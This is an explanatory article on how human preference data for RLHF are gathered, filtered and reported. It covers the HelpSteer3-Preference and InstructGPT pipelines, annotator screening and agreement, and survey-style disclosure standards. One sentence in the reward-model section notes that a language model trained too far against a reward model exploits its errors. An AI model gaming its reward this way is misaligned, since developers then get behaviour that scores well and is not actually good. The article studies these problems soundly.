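# What should be reported about how human feedback and preference data were collected

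## How human preference data are collected and used

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgments of its behaviour. Developers use it when they cannot write down a rule for what counts as good. For example, nobody has a formula for a helpful answer, but most people can say which of two answers they prefer. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces the modern method to work from 2011, in which a machine inferred its goal from comparisons between behaviours. The release of ChatGPT made RLHF widely known, and it is now one of several stages in training a chatbot.

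Annotators (some sources say labellers, raters or crowdworkers) judge which of two or more AI responses to the same prompt is better. The records of their choices are called preference data. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) divides the process into three steps. First, a developer trains a language model to follow instructions. The developer then collects preference data and uses them to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which response people would prefer. Finally, the developer adjusts the language model so that its responses score well with the reward model.

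### From a prompt to a stored choice

A comparison from HelpSteer3-Preference shows how preference data are produced. The chip maker NVIDIA released this set of 40,476 comparisons in March 2025 and described how it was collected at greater length than most developers do. In this example, a user asked for a JavaScript program to scramble a line of text by reversing the order of the words, reversing the letters in each word, and then inserting the first letter of each word between each pair of letters.

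*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) took its coding and multilingual prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations volunteered by ChatGPT users, and its general and scientific prompts from WildChat, a larger and more recent collection. The researchers sampled prompts across a range of languages, topics and difficulty levels, and filtered out unsafe material. For each prompt, two different models from a pool of 17 each wrote a response. A developer working on its own chatbot would usually compare responses from the model in training or a close relative of it, because models write differently and judgments of one model's output are a weaker guide to another's.

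NVIDIA bought the judgments from two data vendors, companies that recruit and manage annotators for AI developers. Scale AI supplied the general, scientific and coding judgments, and Translated supplied the multilingual ones. More than 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions took part, and those who judged code needed work experience in software engineering. According to Lambert, buyer and vendor typically agree on detailed instructions (OpenAI's for its InstructGPT model are a well-known public example), and the judgments then arrive in weekly batches. In a six-week contract of about $500,000, the first batches are mostly for calibration, and the buyer can expect to discard more of the data in them than in later ones.

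In this case, the annotation instructions (everything annotators learn about how to judge) begin with reasons to skip a task, such as real personal information in the conversation or a request for medical advice. Otherwise, the annotator rates each response on five qualities and then compares the two on a scale from −3 (response 1 is much better) to 3 (response 2 is much better). The scale has no zero, so an annotator who finds the responses equal must still favor one. The annotator explains each choice in a sentence or two. Annotators may use a search engine to check facts, but not a language model.

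Three to five annotators judged each pair independently, and NVIDIA then aggregated their scores. It dropped a pair if any annotator had marked both responses as invalid. Otherwise it kept the three scores that agreed most, dropped the pair if these differed by more than 2, and rounded their average to a whole number. The JavaScript pair's scores of −1, −3 and −2 span exactly 2, the largest gap allowed, so the pair was kept with an average of −2. Other pipelines have stricter rules. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook-style guide, describes a typical one with three annotators per pair and a cut-off at 70% agreement. A two-to-one vote is only 67% agreement, so this pipeline keeps only unanimous pairs.

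The last step is to convert the scores into training pairs. In NVIDIA's *Source code for nemo_rl.data.hf_datasets.helpsteer3* (2025), a negative score makes response 1 "chosen" and response 2 "rejected", and a positive score does the reverse. This discards the separate votes, the written reasons and the strength of the preference, so a −1 and a −3 produce the same entry. Averaging can also yield a zero, in which case the code labels response 1 as both chosen and rejected and logs a warning. A model can't learn a preference from such a pair because both responses are the same. Wang and colleagues left these ties out when they trained their reward models.

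"Chosen" means better than the alternative, and Lambert points out that both responses in a pair may be wrong. In the JavaScript example, for instance, two annotators commented separately in writing on the winning program. One found a mistake in the scrambling step, and the other called the code "fully correct". It is unclear from the prompt whether "first letter" refers to the word before or after it is reversed.

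### How a reward model learns from the pairs

A reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that turns a prompt and a response into a single number, the reward *r*. To connect these numbers with people's choices, most developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Suppose the reward model gives response A a reward of 2.0 and response B a reward of 0.5. The difference is 1.5, exp(−1.5) is about 0.22, and the predicted probability that a person prefers A is 1/1.22, or about 82%. The training penalty, or loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the annotator's actual choice: about 0.20 if the annotator chose A, and about 1.70 if the annotator chose B. Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the average loss over many thousands of pairs, which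 raises the rewards of chosen responses relative to those of rejected ones. Wang and colleagues used a scaled version of this loss that gives strong preferences more weight than slight ones, and so uses some of the information about preference strength that a plain chosen/rejected pair leaves out.

The predicted probability depends only on the difference between the two rewards. Rewards of 102.0 and 100.5 would give the same 82%, so a reward means little by itself. The formula also assigns each response one reward, regardless of who is judging. If half the annotators strongly prefer A and the other half strongly prefer B, the best fit gives both responses the same reward, as it would if no annotator had a preference.

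The trained reward model then scores responses in place of the annotators. The language model generates responses to many prompts, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of response more probable. Developers commonly add a penalty for moving too far from the starting model, because the reward model is only an approximation and enough training against it will lead the language model to produce responses that exploit its errors. Some developers skip the separate reward model and train the language model directly on the preference pairs, a method called direct preference optimization.

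The choice of comparisons can make a large difference to the result. Wang and colleagues started from Meta's Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which scored 62.4 on Arena Hard, a benchmark of 500 difficult user prompts. After training against a reward model built from the general, scientific and coding comparisons, it scored 87.0. With a reward model built from the multilingual comparisons it reached only 69.8. (An AI judge does the scoring on Arena Hard, so these are not gains in human approval.)

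The two reward models also differed in how much length affected their accuracy. When both the good and bad answers were short, each model picked the good one about 85% of the time. When the bad answer was long, the multilingual reward model picked the good one 78% of the time, compared with 60% for the other model.

The data may differ partly because they came from different vendors. Scores from Scale AI's annotators cluster around "better" in one direction or the other, while scores from Translated's annotators cluster around zero. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its annotators, openly or not, to give firmer judgments, or that the multilingual prompts were easier and the responses closer in quality. The vendor and the type of prompt changed together, so the data do not show which explanation is right.

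### Ratings, comments and thumbs-up

Pairwise choice is the most common form of feedback for training reward models, but it comes in several versions. Lambert describes a five-point scale with a tie in the middle and an eight-point scale without ties, which came from early work at the AI company Anthropic. Training in the Anthropic case still reduced each answer to a choice between two responses.

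A rating scores one response on its own, for instance from 1 (very poor) to 5 (excellent). Developers can turn ratings into preference pairs by treating the best-rated response to a prompt as preferred over a lower-rated one, even if no annotator compared the two side by side.

Written feedback carries more information but takes more work to use. The description published with NVIDIA's *HelpSteer 3* dataset covers a companion set of 40,821 samples, with up to three comments on each response, each two to ten sentences long. Another 14,461 samples cover edits to responses. NVIDIA used this data to train models that criticise and revise answers.

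Ordinary users also give feedback. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down rates a single response and comes from users who choose to click, usually without any instructions. Some products occasionally show a user two responses and ask for a choice, and the public website Arena is built around such choices. Developers can also infer preferences from behaviour that had nothing to do with AI. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) describes the Stanford Human Preferences dataset as containing 385,000 preferences inferred from votes on Reddit comments. If a later comment has a higher score than an earlier one, the dataset treats the later comment as preferred. People wrote both comments, and the voters were never asked to compare them.

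Any of these kinds of preference data can be used for training or evaluation, and the records look the same either way. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) used human comparisons only for evaluation. Three non-expert annotators compared responses from before and after training, anonymised and in random order. When one dataset serves both purposes, it matters how the developer splits it. NVIDIA sets aside 5% of its comparisons for validation. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) splits its data by participant, so the test covers people whose judgments were not used in training. This makes the test harder, but more informative about how the model will perform with new users.

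### What AI feedback has replaced, and what developers still buy

Much of the routine comparison of responses no longer requires a person. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a language model uses a written principle to pick the better of two responses, and the rest of the training is unchanged. Lambert says AI feedback has become a default method and advises newcomers to start with it. Its lower cost is a major reason. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* puts a human comparison at $2 to $5 and an AI comparison at about a tenth of that, with 85–90% agreement between AI judges and humans. For mathematics and code, automatic checks of the answer can often replace judgment. For open-ended tasks, AI judges increasingly use rubrics, which are lists of criteria specific to each prompt.

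Developers still use human data. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human judgments are noisy but have little bias, while AI judgments are consistent but share systematic errors. Some developers therefore send the hard cases to people and the rest to a model. Nobody outside the companies knows the proportions of human and AI feedback used to train the latest models.

AI developers increasingly pay people for specialist work. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) describes vendors that place doctors, lawyers and engineers with AI companies to teach and grade models. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of a report on the finances of one of these vendors, Mercor, puts the company's revenue at $614 million for the first half of 2026. That was 70% more than a year earlier, and about 91% of it came from developers of foundation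 models.

That should not be read as spending on preference data. According to 虎嗅网's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), a Chinese article on the industry, demand has shifted from labels to whole tasks, simulated working environments, and the programs and scoring rules that check the results. Some buyers now also test whether purchased data improve a model, and stop using vendors whose data turn out to be poor.

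Some judgments can only come from a particular person. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* studied how chatbots should use what they remember about a user, and recruited participants through Prolific, a website for paid research studies. Each participant compared responses in light of a profile drawn from their own ChatGPT history. After quality filtering, 821 judgments from 87 people remained.

### What a released record contains

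A record in HelpSteer3-Preference contains the subject area, the language, the conversation up to the last prompt, the two responses and the merged score. It also includes up to three individual scores, each with the annotator's short explanation. Many datasets offer only the prompt and the chosen and rejected responses, so this is a fairly generous record. Even so, a reader cannot learn from it:

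- who gave each score, or whether the same person also judged the next pair or a thousand others, because there is no annotator identifier;
- the annotators' country, age, training or experience;
- what the instructions said, and what the annotator saw on the screen;
- how much the annotator earned and how long the judgment took;
- which of the 17 models wrote each response;
- what the discarded scores were, and which pairs NVIDIA removed entirely.

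NVIDIA kept the three scores closest to one another, so the published scores understate how much the annotators disagreed. The discarded scores therefore matter to anyone who wants to measure that disagreement.

The accompanying paper fills some of these gaps. Wang and colleagues print the guidelines, give the share of annotators from each country for each part of the dataset, and describe the vendors' pay policies without stating amounts. These details describe the annotators as a group, so a reader cannot connect them to individual judgments. For example, 57% of the annotators for the general comparisons were in the United States and 17% in Britain, but a reader cannot tell from the data whether the two groups preferred different answers.

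## What makes a preference dataset interpretable

A preference dataset is interpretable if readers can tell which conclusions it supports. Readers may want to judge whether the labels measure what they are reported to measure, find out whose judgments the labels represent, or collect comparable data again, perhaps in another language or for a newer model. Each use requires different information.

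Survey researchers have faced the same problems for decades. In the position paper *Insights from Survey Methodology can Improve Training Data*, Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024) note that labelling is much like answering a web survey, because a person reads something, considers a few fixed answers and picks one. Survey researchers treat every stage as a possible source of error. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) applies this approach to AI evaluation. A measurement error makes a recorded answer differ from the truth, or from what the person really thinks. A representation error makes the people who answered differ from the population the survey is about.

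### Measurement, representation and repetition

Annotators can label a response "better" for several reasons. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) compared annotators' overall scores for responses with their ratings of ten specific types of error. Refusals to answer had the largest effect on the overall score, while factual errors and inconsistencies had much smaller effects. The overall scores are therefore only weak evidence of accuracy.

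The form of the question also matters. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) found pairs of responses whose separate ratings disagreed with a side-by-side choice. In one such case, annotators who compared the responses justified their choice by pointing to differences, such as the losing response being "a bit unnatural". The explanations for the separate ratings were mostly reasons why each response was good.

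Readers can misinterpret preference labels if they don't know which answers annotators could choose from. The scale in HelpSteer3-Preference has no zero, and a reader who doesn't know this will take every −1 and 1 for a real preference, though some may come from annotators who saw no difference.

Readers also need to know what counts as a correct label. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) separates tasks with one true answer for everyone from tasks where the true answer depends on the person. If two annotators disagree about whether a program runs, one of them is wrong, but both may have reported their views accurately if they disagree about which of two poems is better.

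Accurate labels can still misrepresent a population. Suppose 80% of a dataset's annotators are under 40 and choose the chattier response 70% of the time, while the other 20% are older and choose it 30% of the time. If everyone judges the same number of pairs, the dataset will show a 62% preference for chattiness. Among users split evenly between the two age groups, the figure would be 50%. Survey researchers correct for this by giving more weight to under-represented groups. A reader can reweight preference data this way only if the dataset includes the annotator's age group for each label and the target population is clear. As Eckman and colleagues note, "population" could mean the people who use a model or everyone it affects.

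Collecting comparable preference data requires a similar source of responses as well as the same instructions. *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) analysed two datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment, whose annotators received the same instruction to start conversations about values. The paired responses in PRISM differ mostly in style, tone and whether the model answers at all, while those in Community Alignment differ more in content, such as whether they mention environmental issues. This is probably because PRISM drew its responses from 21 different models, whereas Community Alignment had one model write four responses with "diverse values". Annotators can express a preference only about differences they see, so a team that reused PRISM's instructions with another source of responses would measure preferences about different things.

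### Good reporting and good data

The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), the professional body for American pollsters and survey researchers, has written rules for what its members must disclose. Its *Disclosure Standards*, revised in June 2026, require researchers to release 12 items with their results, including the sponsor, the exact question wording, the instructions to interviewers, how they recruited and paid participants, and how they checked the data. Researchers must provide seven more, such as how they trained and supervised interviewers, within 30 days of a request. The newest of the 12, set out in AAPOR's *Items for Immediate Disclosure* (2026), covers what researchers used AI for and how they checked its output.

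Since 2014, AAPOR has also run a voluntary scheme for organisations that pledge to follow these rules. Committee members review two reports from each organisation every two years. According to AAPOR's *Transparency Initiative Update*, one common fault is an incomplete account of who a sample leaves out. A list of addresses might cover only 97% of adults because it misses new buildings. For preference data, the equivalent gap would be people who cannot or will not join a vendor's workforce.

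Membership in AAPOR's *Transparency Initiative* does not certify that a survey is good. AAPOR states on the initiative's page that it "makes no judgment about the approach, quality or rigor" of the methods. A pollster could interview the first 50 people outside one supermarket and comply in full by disclosing everything, and readers would then know not to generalise from the result.

If a paper does not mention attention checks, readers cannot tell whether the researchers ran none or ran them and left them out, so the omission alone is not evidence of bad work. AAPOR addresses this by requiring researchers to say so if they did not weight the data or took no steps to ensure quality. The journal *Public Opinion Quarterly* applies the same principle in *Appendix A*, a template that every article must complete, which asks authors to explain why any item does not apply. A preference dataset paper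 could do the same in one short sentence, such as "We did not screen annotators."

Good reporting and good data tend to go together in polling. In 538's *What are the best pollsters in America?* (2024), pollsters that belonged to the Transparency Initiative or shared data with the Roper Center, a polling archive, were about 1.8 points more accurate in 2022 than pollsters that did neither, and over 3.5 points more accurate in 2000. But 538 sorted the pollsters by their status in December 2023, and the initiative did not exist in 2000, so joining it cannot explain the earlier gap. Plausibly, careful firms are more willing to disclose their methods and data. 538 also found accurate pollsters that disclose little.

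Knowing a poll's methods does not tell a reader how accurate it is. An AAPOR (2025) task force compared the methods of 2024 US election polls with their errors. Sampling strategy and interview mode had little consistent relation to accuracy, although the way firms predicted who would vote seemed to matter more. Incomplete disclosure limited the analysis. The task force asked 86 prolific pollsters for more information, but only 39 completed its questionnaire and 24 shared data. It could still check each poll against the election result. Preference data have no comparable outcome to check against, so readers depend more on what a paper reports about its methods.

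### When to require a detail

Nobody can report everything, so a standard needs some way to choose. A reasonable one would require a detail only if it meets four conditions:

1. A reader draws an inference from the data, such as "people prefer shorter answers".
2. The inference would change if the detail were different.
3. The reader cannot recover the detail from the released data.
4. Disclosure does not cost more, in privacy, labour or secrecy, than it is worth.

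This test is a proposal, but AAPOR's rules already contain parts of it. Pollsters must publish any context that "might reasonably be expected to influence responses". They may describe proprietary methods in general terms, and they remove identifying information before they share data.

Readers can infer some of what annotators preferred from the data itself. Movva and colleagues trained a small neural network to find recurring differences between paired responses, such as emojis or refusals, and tested which of them predicted annotators' choices. On average, these features achieved 67% of a full reward model's improvement over guessing. In votes from Arena, a refusal cut a response's predicted chance of winning by 31 percentage points. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) describes another method for turning a set of choices into written principles that could explain them.

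However, the recorded choices do not show why annotators made them. Annotators who dislike refusals will leave the same records as annotators whose instructions tell them to mark refusals down. Merged labels also hide whether a choice was unanimous or narrow. In the position paper *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, Xu, Santosh T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025) observe that major public preference datasets either use a single annotator or publish one consensus label.

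Readers need the **annotation instructions** to interpret the labels. If annotators consistently choose shorter answers, a reader might infer that people like brevity. But if the instructions told them to favour brevity, the data mainly show that they complied. Publishing the instructions takes little work because the document already exists, and a developer can remove confidential passages or harmful examples and say that it has done so. Published instructions are evidence only of what the developer asked for, since annotators may not have read them. Eckman and colleagues cite research showing that survey respondents often skip instructions, especially when they think they already understand the question.

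**Annotators' political views** are a harder case because their relevance depends on what someone wants to infer from the data. They are unlikely to matter in a study of which of two sorting programs people prefer, but they matter more for judgments about offensive language. In one study that Eckman and colleagues cite, conservative annotators were less likely to flag anti-Black language.

Movva and colleagues report that in Community Alignment, emphasising sustainability cut a response's predicted chance of winning by 34 percentage points. The examples suggested that this was because sustainability had little to do with what the users had asked. Hostility to environmentalism among the annotators was a less likely explanation, partly because a published figure showed that 75% of them had described themselves as centrist or left-leaning.

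Political views are also riskier to report, because they are sensitive and could help to identify someone in a small group. Some crowdworkers also give false answers to demographic questions to protect their privacy. Publishing only group totals reduces the risk, but readers cannot use them to reweight individual labels. A sensible rule would require totals when the prompts cover political or social questions and the authors asked annotators about their political views. In other cases, it would require only a statement of whether the authors asked. Linking views to individual labels needs a stronger justification and a large enough group of annotators.

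Developers don't need to report the brand of their annotation software. If two products show annotators the same screens, no inference about the annotators' preferences depends on which product the developer bought. The screens do matter, though. Eckman and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers randomly assigned annotators to label tweets for hate speech and offensive language on either one screen or two. Those who used two screens flagged more tweets in both categories. A screenshot would therefore be more informative than a product name. AAPOR's rules similarly encourage screenshots of self-administered surveys and require the software's name only when the software does the coding itself. By the same reasoning, developers should disclose, as part of the method, any annotation tool that suggests answers to annotators.

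### Three objections

A model's performance is useful evidence about the preference dataset it was trained on, but it does not replace information about who the annotators were, because it also reflects the starting model, the training method and the benchmark. *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models* adds that it is unclear whether language models accurately learn the preferences in their feedback data. A model may therefore perform well because it failed to learn a flaw in the data, or poorly because it failed to learn what was valuable.

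*The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) found that developers had rarely released reward models or tested them rigorously. Better tests now exist, and they can reveal a problem in the data without identifying its cause. Movva and colleagues trained a reward model on Arena votes and measured its accuracy on the safety questions in RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models. It scored 8.9%, when guessing would give 25%, and the researchers had to study the data to find out why. When they reversed the labels on 1,000 pairs in which voters had tended to prefer an unsafe answer to a refusal, accuracy rose to 46.2%.

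When developers evaluate models with preference data, they calculate the ratings from the labels. Reversing the labels on the same kind of pair changed the Arena ratings of 16 of 30 models by at least 50 points. A reader cannot use the ratings to decide which set of labels to trust, because that argument would be circular.

A detail should be reported only if there is evidence, or at least a good reason to think, that it changes the labels enough to affect an inference. Without this limit, the list of details could be endless, since annotators might judge differently before lunch or on a smaller screen. Researchers can often measure how much a detail matters. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* divided the variation in scores on 141 AI safety items among its possible sources. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8%, while the wording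 of the prompt accounted for less than 0.5%. The judges were AI models, so the figures may not apply to people, but researchers could do the same analysis with human annotators. Reporting lists also don't have to grow quickly. AAPOR's checklist for immediate disclosure had 11 items in 2021, and the 2026 version has 12.

Preference labels need more explanation than factual labels, although both depend on the annotator. Eckman and colleagues cite a study in which Americans were more likely than Indians to see a bird in an ambiguous image. But a reader who doubts the label "bicycle" can usually look at the photo, and there is no such check on the label "better". People also often form an opinion only when someone asks for it, which makes the answer more sensitive to wording and to whatever came before. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick add that reinforcement learning assumes stable rewards, while human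 preferences drift over time. The same concerns apply to labels such as "toxic" or "offensive", so the amount of explanation should depend on how much room a task leaves for judgment, even if the result isn't called preference data.

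## Recruitment, screening and the spread of work among annotators

The annotators behind a preference dataset are the people left after several rounds of selection. Each round can change the labels, so it helps to keep five groups apart:

- the target population, whose preferences the data should represent, such as everyone who uses a chatbot in English;
- the pool that a vendor or platform invites;
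- the people who pass the screening;
- the people who take up the work and stay;
- the people whose labels remain in the final data.

"We used 40 annotators" could mean that 40 people passed screening, that 40 did some of the labeling, or that the final dataset contains labels from 40. People who find the work dull or upsetting probably leave sooner, so the later labels in a long project may come mostly from people who didn't mind it.

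### Screening for agreement

Developers often screen annotators by comparing their answers with those of experts or the researchers themselves. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a review of the training method, describes keeping only annotators who agree closely with experts. This selects for skill when the question is whether a program runs, but when the question is which of two good answers is nicer, it also selects for people who share the experts' taste.

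Suppose 50 of 100 candidates like short answers, 50 like long ones, and the researchers like short ones. Length affects only some of the test questions, so candidates who like short answers match the researchers 85% of the time and the others 65%. With 20 questions and a pass mark of 15, about 47 of the candidates who like short answers will pass, but only about 12 of those who like long ones. About four out of five people who pass will like short answers, although the pool was evenly split and hardly anyone failed for incompetence.

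OpenAI described a real test of this kind for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the vendor Scale AI. They wanted people who could recognise harmful text and were sensitive to the preferences of different groups. They assessed each candidate in four ways:

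1. The candidate flagged sensitive text, and the researchers compared the flags with their own.
2. The candidate ranked several responses to a prompt, and the researchers compared the ranking with their own.
3. The candidate wrote responses to delicate prompts, and the researchers graded them from 1 to 7.
4. The candidate named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to identify sensitive speech.

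The researchers aimed for 75% agreement on flags and rankings and an average grade of 6 for the writing, but these were soft cut-offs and the final choice was subjective. Most of the test favored candidates who judged or wrote as the researchers would. But OpenAI used the question about topics and cultural groups to assemble a team that covered a wide range of them, since it could not legally hire by demographic group.

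Ouyang and colleagues also hired a separate group from the same vendors without a screening test, and used none of its work for training. These unscreened annotators agreed with one another 77.3% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the screened team. If the test had simply picked like-minded people, the screened team should have agreed more. However, the two rates may not be directly comparable. OpenAI told annotators to put helpfulness first when they labelled training data, and truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations, so the two groups may have worked partly under different rules. The test also measured agreement with the researchers, not agreement among annotators.

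Screened and unscreened annotators preferred InstructGPT to the older GPT-3 at about the same rate, so a reader can infer that this result did not depend on the screening. A reader can also see that the screening may have pushed the training labels towards the researchers' own views.

It is unclear how much the screening test changed the labels. Ouyang and colleagues mention "an initial pool of labeler candidates" without giving its size, and a test that rejected 5 of 45 people would have changed the labels much less than one that rejected 400 of 440. The best evidence would be the rejected candidates' rankings, which would show what the labeling team might have preferred without the test. Readers also can't look for disagreement in the training labels, because most comparisons were each judged by only one contractor. Still, OpenAI disclosed more here than it did later. *Decoding Alignment*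 (2025), a survey of developers' documents, found no further information about how the company hired and prepared annotators for GPT-4 and follow-up work.

### Experts and their credentials

NVIDIA selected the annotators for HelpSteer3-Preference partly by credentials. Wang and colleagues required software experience for code, a relevant degree for science questions and fluency for the multilingual prompts. Requirements were lower for the general prompts. Because credentials reveal little about taste, this kind of screening is less likely to select annotators who share the researchers' preferences. It also means that people who judged a physics answer could probably follow it.

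That inference depends on how good the vendor's checks are. According to an *Inc.* investigation retold by Futurism, contributors to a Scale AI programme submitted large amounts of spam between March 2023 and April 2024, and many lacked the advanced degrees the work often required. NVIDIA's annotation started later, in August 2024, so this is a reason to ask about verification, not evidence against HelpSteer3. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* documents a black market in European accounts for AI training work, which pays more in Europe than in poorer countries. Someone who labels through a bought account is not the person who passed the test, and the country on record may also be wrong.

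Even a well-documented project can leave readers unsure whom its annotator total includes. The preference data had about 6,400 annotators, but *HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a companion paper about written feedback on the same prompts, reports over 7,000. The companion project also used separate annotators to edit responses, which may explain the difference. Reporting the number of annotators at each stage would show whom each total includes.

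### Choosing which labels to keep

Selection continues after the annotators have finished. The scores in HelpSteer3-Preference have an agreement coefficient (a measure of agreement beyond chance) of 0.89, where 1 is perfect. Wang and colleagues credit strict recruitment, the removal of under-performing annotators, and the removal of outlying scores and high-disagreement pairs. Strict recruitment may have found experts who really agree, but removing outlying scores and high-disagreement pairs discards evidence of disagreement.

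Suppose five annotators score a pair of responses −3, −2, 1, 2 and 2. NVIDIA's rule keeps the three closest scores, which are 1, 2 and 2. Two of the five people clearly preferred response 1, but the published record shows a unanimous vote for response 2.

Other projects exclude annotators entirely if their answers look like spam. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025) tested three common ways of finding spammers from their labels alone. It used two datasets in which earlier quality checks had identified the spammers. One contained safety ratings from 123 annotators, including 19 spammers, and the other contained opinion survey answers from 207 crowdworkers, including 40 spammers.

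The methods often removed people who merely disagreed. On the safety ratings, two of the three methods identified spammers slightly better than removing nobody, but only while they removed less than a tenth of the annotators. On the opinion survey, none did better than removing nobody. Once a method removed more than about 5% of annotators, the average labels moved further from those of the genuine annotators.

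The methods failed partly because they assume that spammers answer at random. Most of the real spammers gave answers similar to everyone else's, and the recognisable ones tended to repeat one answer. Wherever "No" is the usual answer, someone who clicks "No" every time will agree with the majority more often than a careful person with an unusual opinion.

Fleisig and colleagues considered 22 datasets and found only these two suitable, largely because researchers seldom keep or publish the labels they remove. If a dataset kept and flagged those labels, readers could apply their own filter.

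### When a few people do most of the work

The number of annotators can also mislead if some of them did far more than others. A simple correction is the effective number of annotators, where n_i is the number of items that annotator i labelled:

N_eff = (sum of n_i)² / (sum of n_i²)

The effective number of annotators, N_eff, is the square of the total number of labels divided by the sum of the squares of each annotator's count. If 100 people label the same number of items each, N_eff is 100. If 10 people label 500 items each and 90 label 50 each, the total is 9,500 and the sum of the squares is 2,725,000, so N_eff is 9,500² / 2,725,000, or about 33. The average label depends on individual tastes as much as it would if 33 people had shared the work equally.

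If annotators are independent draws from a population, and their personal rates of choosing, say, the longer answer have a standard deviation of s, then differences in their tastes add an uncertainty of s/√N_eff to the overall average. If s is 15 percentage points, this uncertainty is 1.5 points for 100 equal contributors and 2.6 points in the uneven case. More labels from the same people in the same proportions would not reduce it. N_eff does not account for bias that the whole team shares, such as bias from screening.

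Few projects publish the figures needed to calculate N_eff, though Community Alignment does give some on workload. *WebGPT* (2021), which describes an OpenAI model that answered questions using a web browser, also gives some. The project used 56 contractors, and the top five provided around half of the data. Even if the work was otherwise spread as evenly as possible, N_eff was at most about 18.

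For other datasets, readers can only calculate averages. InstructGPT's roughly 33,000 training prompts for the reward model average about 830 per contractor. Each contractor ranked between four and nine responses to a prompt, and a ranking of nine yields 36 comparisons, all from one person's judgment of one prompt. HelpSteer3-Preference averages only about 19 published scores per annotator, but without annotator identifiers, nobody outside the project can tell how many more the busiest annotators contributed.

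Concentrating the work among a few annotators matters more if a model learns their habits. Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, tested for this in three datasets of questions and sentences written by crowdworkers. A language model could often recognise the most productive writers from their text. On one dataset, OpenBookQA, accuracy was 12 to 23 percentage points lower when the model was tested on writers it had not seen in training than when the data were split at random.

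Geva and colleagues tested whether those writers had simply produced harder questions. They took the most productive writers one at a time and moved 10–30% of each one's examples into the training set. Accuracy on the rest of that writer's examples rose by 10 to 20 points in two of the datasets, so the model's earlier errors came at least partly from unfamiliarity with the writer's habits. In the third and largest dataset, where the work was more evenly spread, accuracy barely changed.

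A preference label reflects its annotator much less than a written question does, so the effect should be smaller. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues divided their annotators into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the choices of annotators in the training groups 72.4% of the time and those of the group left out 69.6%. That is a modest drop, but all five groups came from the same hand-picked team, and accuracy could drop further when predicting the public's choices.

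### Whether a person made the judgment

An annotator can now paste both responses into a chatbot and click on whichever one it recommends. The chatbot's judgment is then recorded as a human's. Such labels may also look unusually reliable, because annotators who consult the same chatbot will tend to agree.

Most evidence on AI use by crowd workers comes from written answers. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran a five-minute survey about drones in July and August 2025, with about 50 people each on Prolific and Amazon Mechanical Turk, and recorded keystrokes, pasting and switches between browser tabs. They suspected AI use by under 10% of participants on Prolific and over 80% on Mechanical Turk. Every participant had an approval rating above 98%, so a high rating is little protection. The researchers could not confirm who had used AI, and some participants may only have used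 it to polish their own words.

Attempts to prevent AI use had mixed results. When Xu and Malkin asked another group on Prolific not to use AI, they detected no use. When they disabled copying and pasting on Mechanical Turk, suspected use fell, but so did data quality. Ordinary attention checks don't help much, because language models pass them. The survey predates the general release of AI agents that can operate a browser and could complete a whole labelling task. In the researchers' trials, such agents often identified themselves as AI and declined to answer surveys meant for people, but a project shouldn't rely on that.

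Researchers have no settled way of dealing with the problem. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected free text through crowdsourcing, 44 had noticed AI-generated answers. Among those with over five years' experience the figure was 60%, which suggests that some of the others had missed it. The usual clues were an AI-like style and very fast completion. Of the 44, 57% excluded affected answers, 27% kept some with a warning label, and 14% kept some without any special treatment. (Respondents could choose more than one.)

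None of this shows how common AI use is among people who label preferences. A click contains no text to examine, so the main clues are timing, browser records and any written explanation. Wang and colleagues report that both of NVIDIA's vendors took "several measures" to enforce its ban on language models, but they don't name the measures. Readers also need to know what the project checked, how many people or labels it flagged, and what it did with them. A project that made no checks should say so. Publishing exact detection thresholds could help people cheat, so a project can reasonably keep those private.

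### What to report

Six items meet the test for a required detail, because each can change an inference and a reader usually can't recover it from the data:

- the target population, the vendor or platform for each part of the data, and the conditions for joining;
- the screening test, the pass mark, and whose answers counted as correct;
- the number of people and labels at each stage, with reasons for losses;
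- the number of labels per annotator, or at least N_eff and the share from the busiest few;
- the rules for removing annotators and labels;
- the policy on AI use, the checks and their results.

Pseudonymous annotator identifiers in the data would be enough to report how the work was divided. If a contract keeps vendors' names secret, calling them "vendor A" and "vendor B" would still let readers compare their labels.

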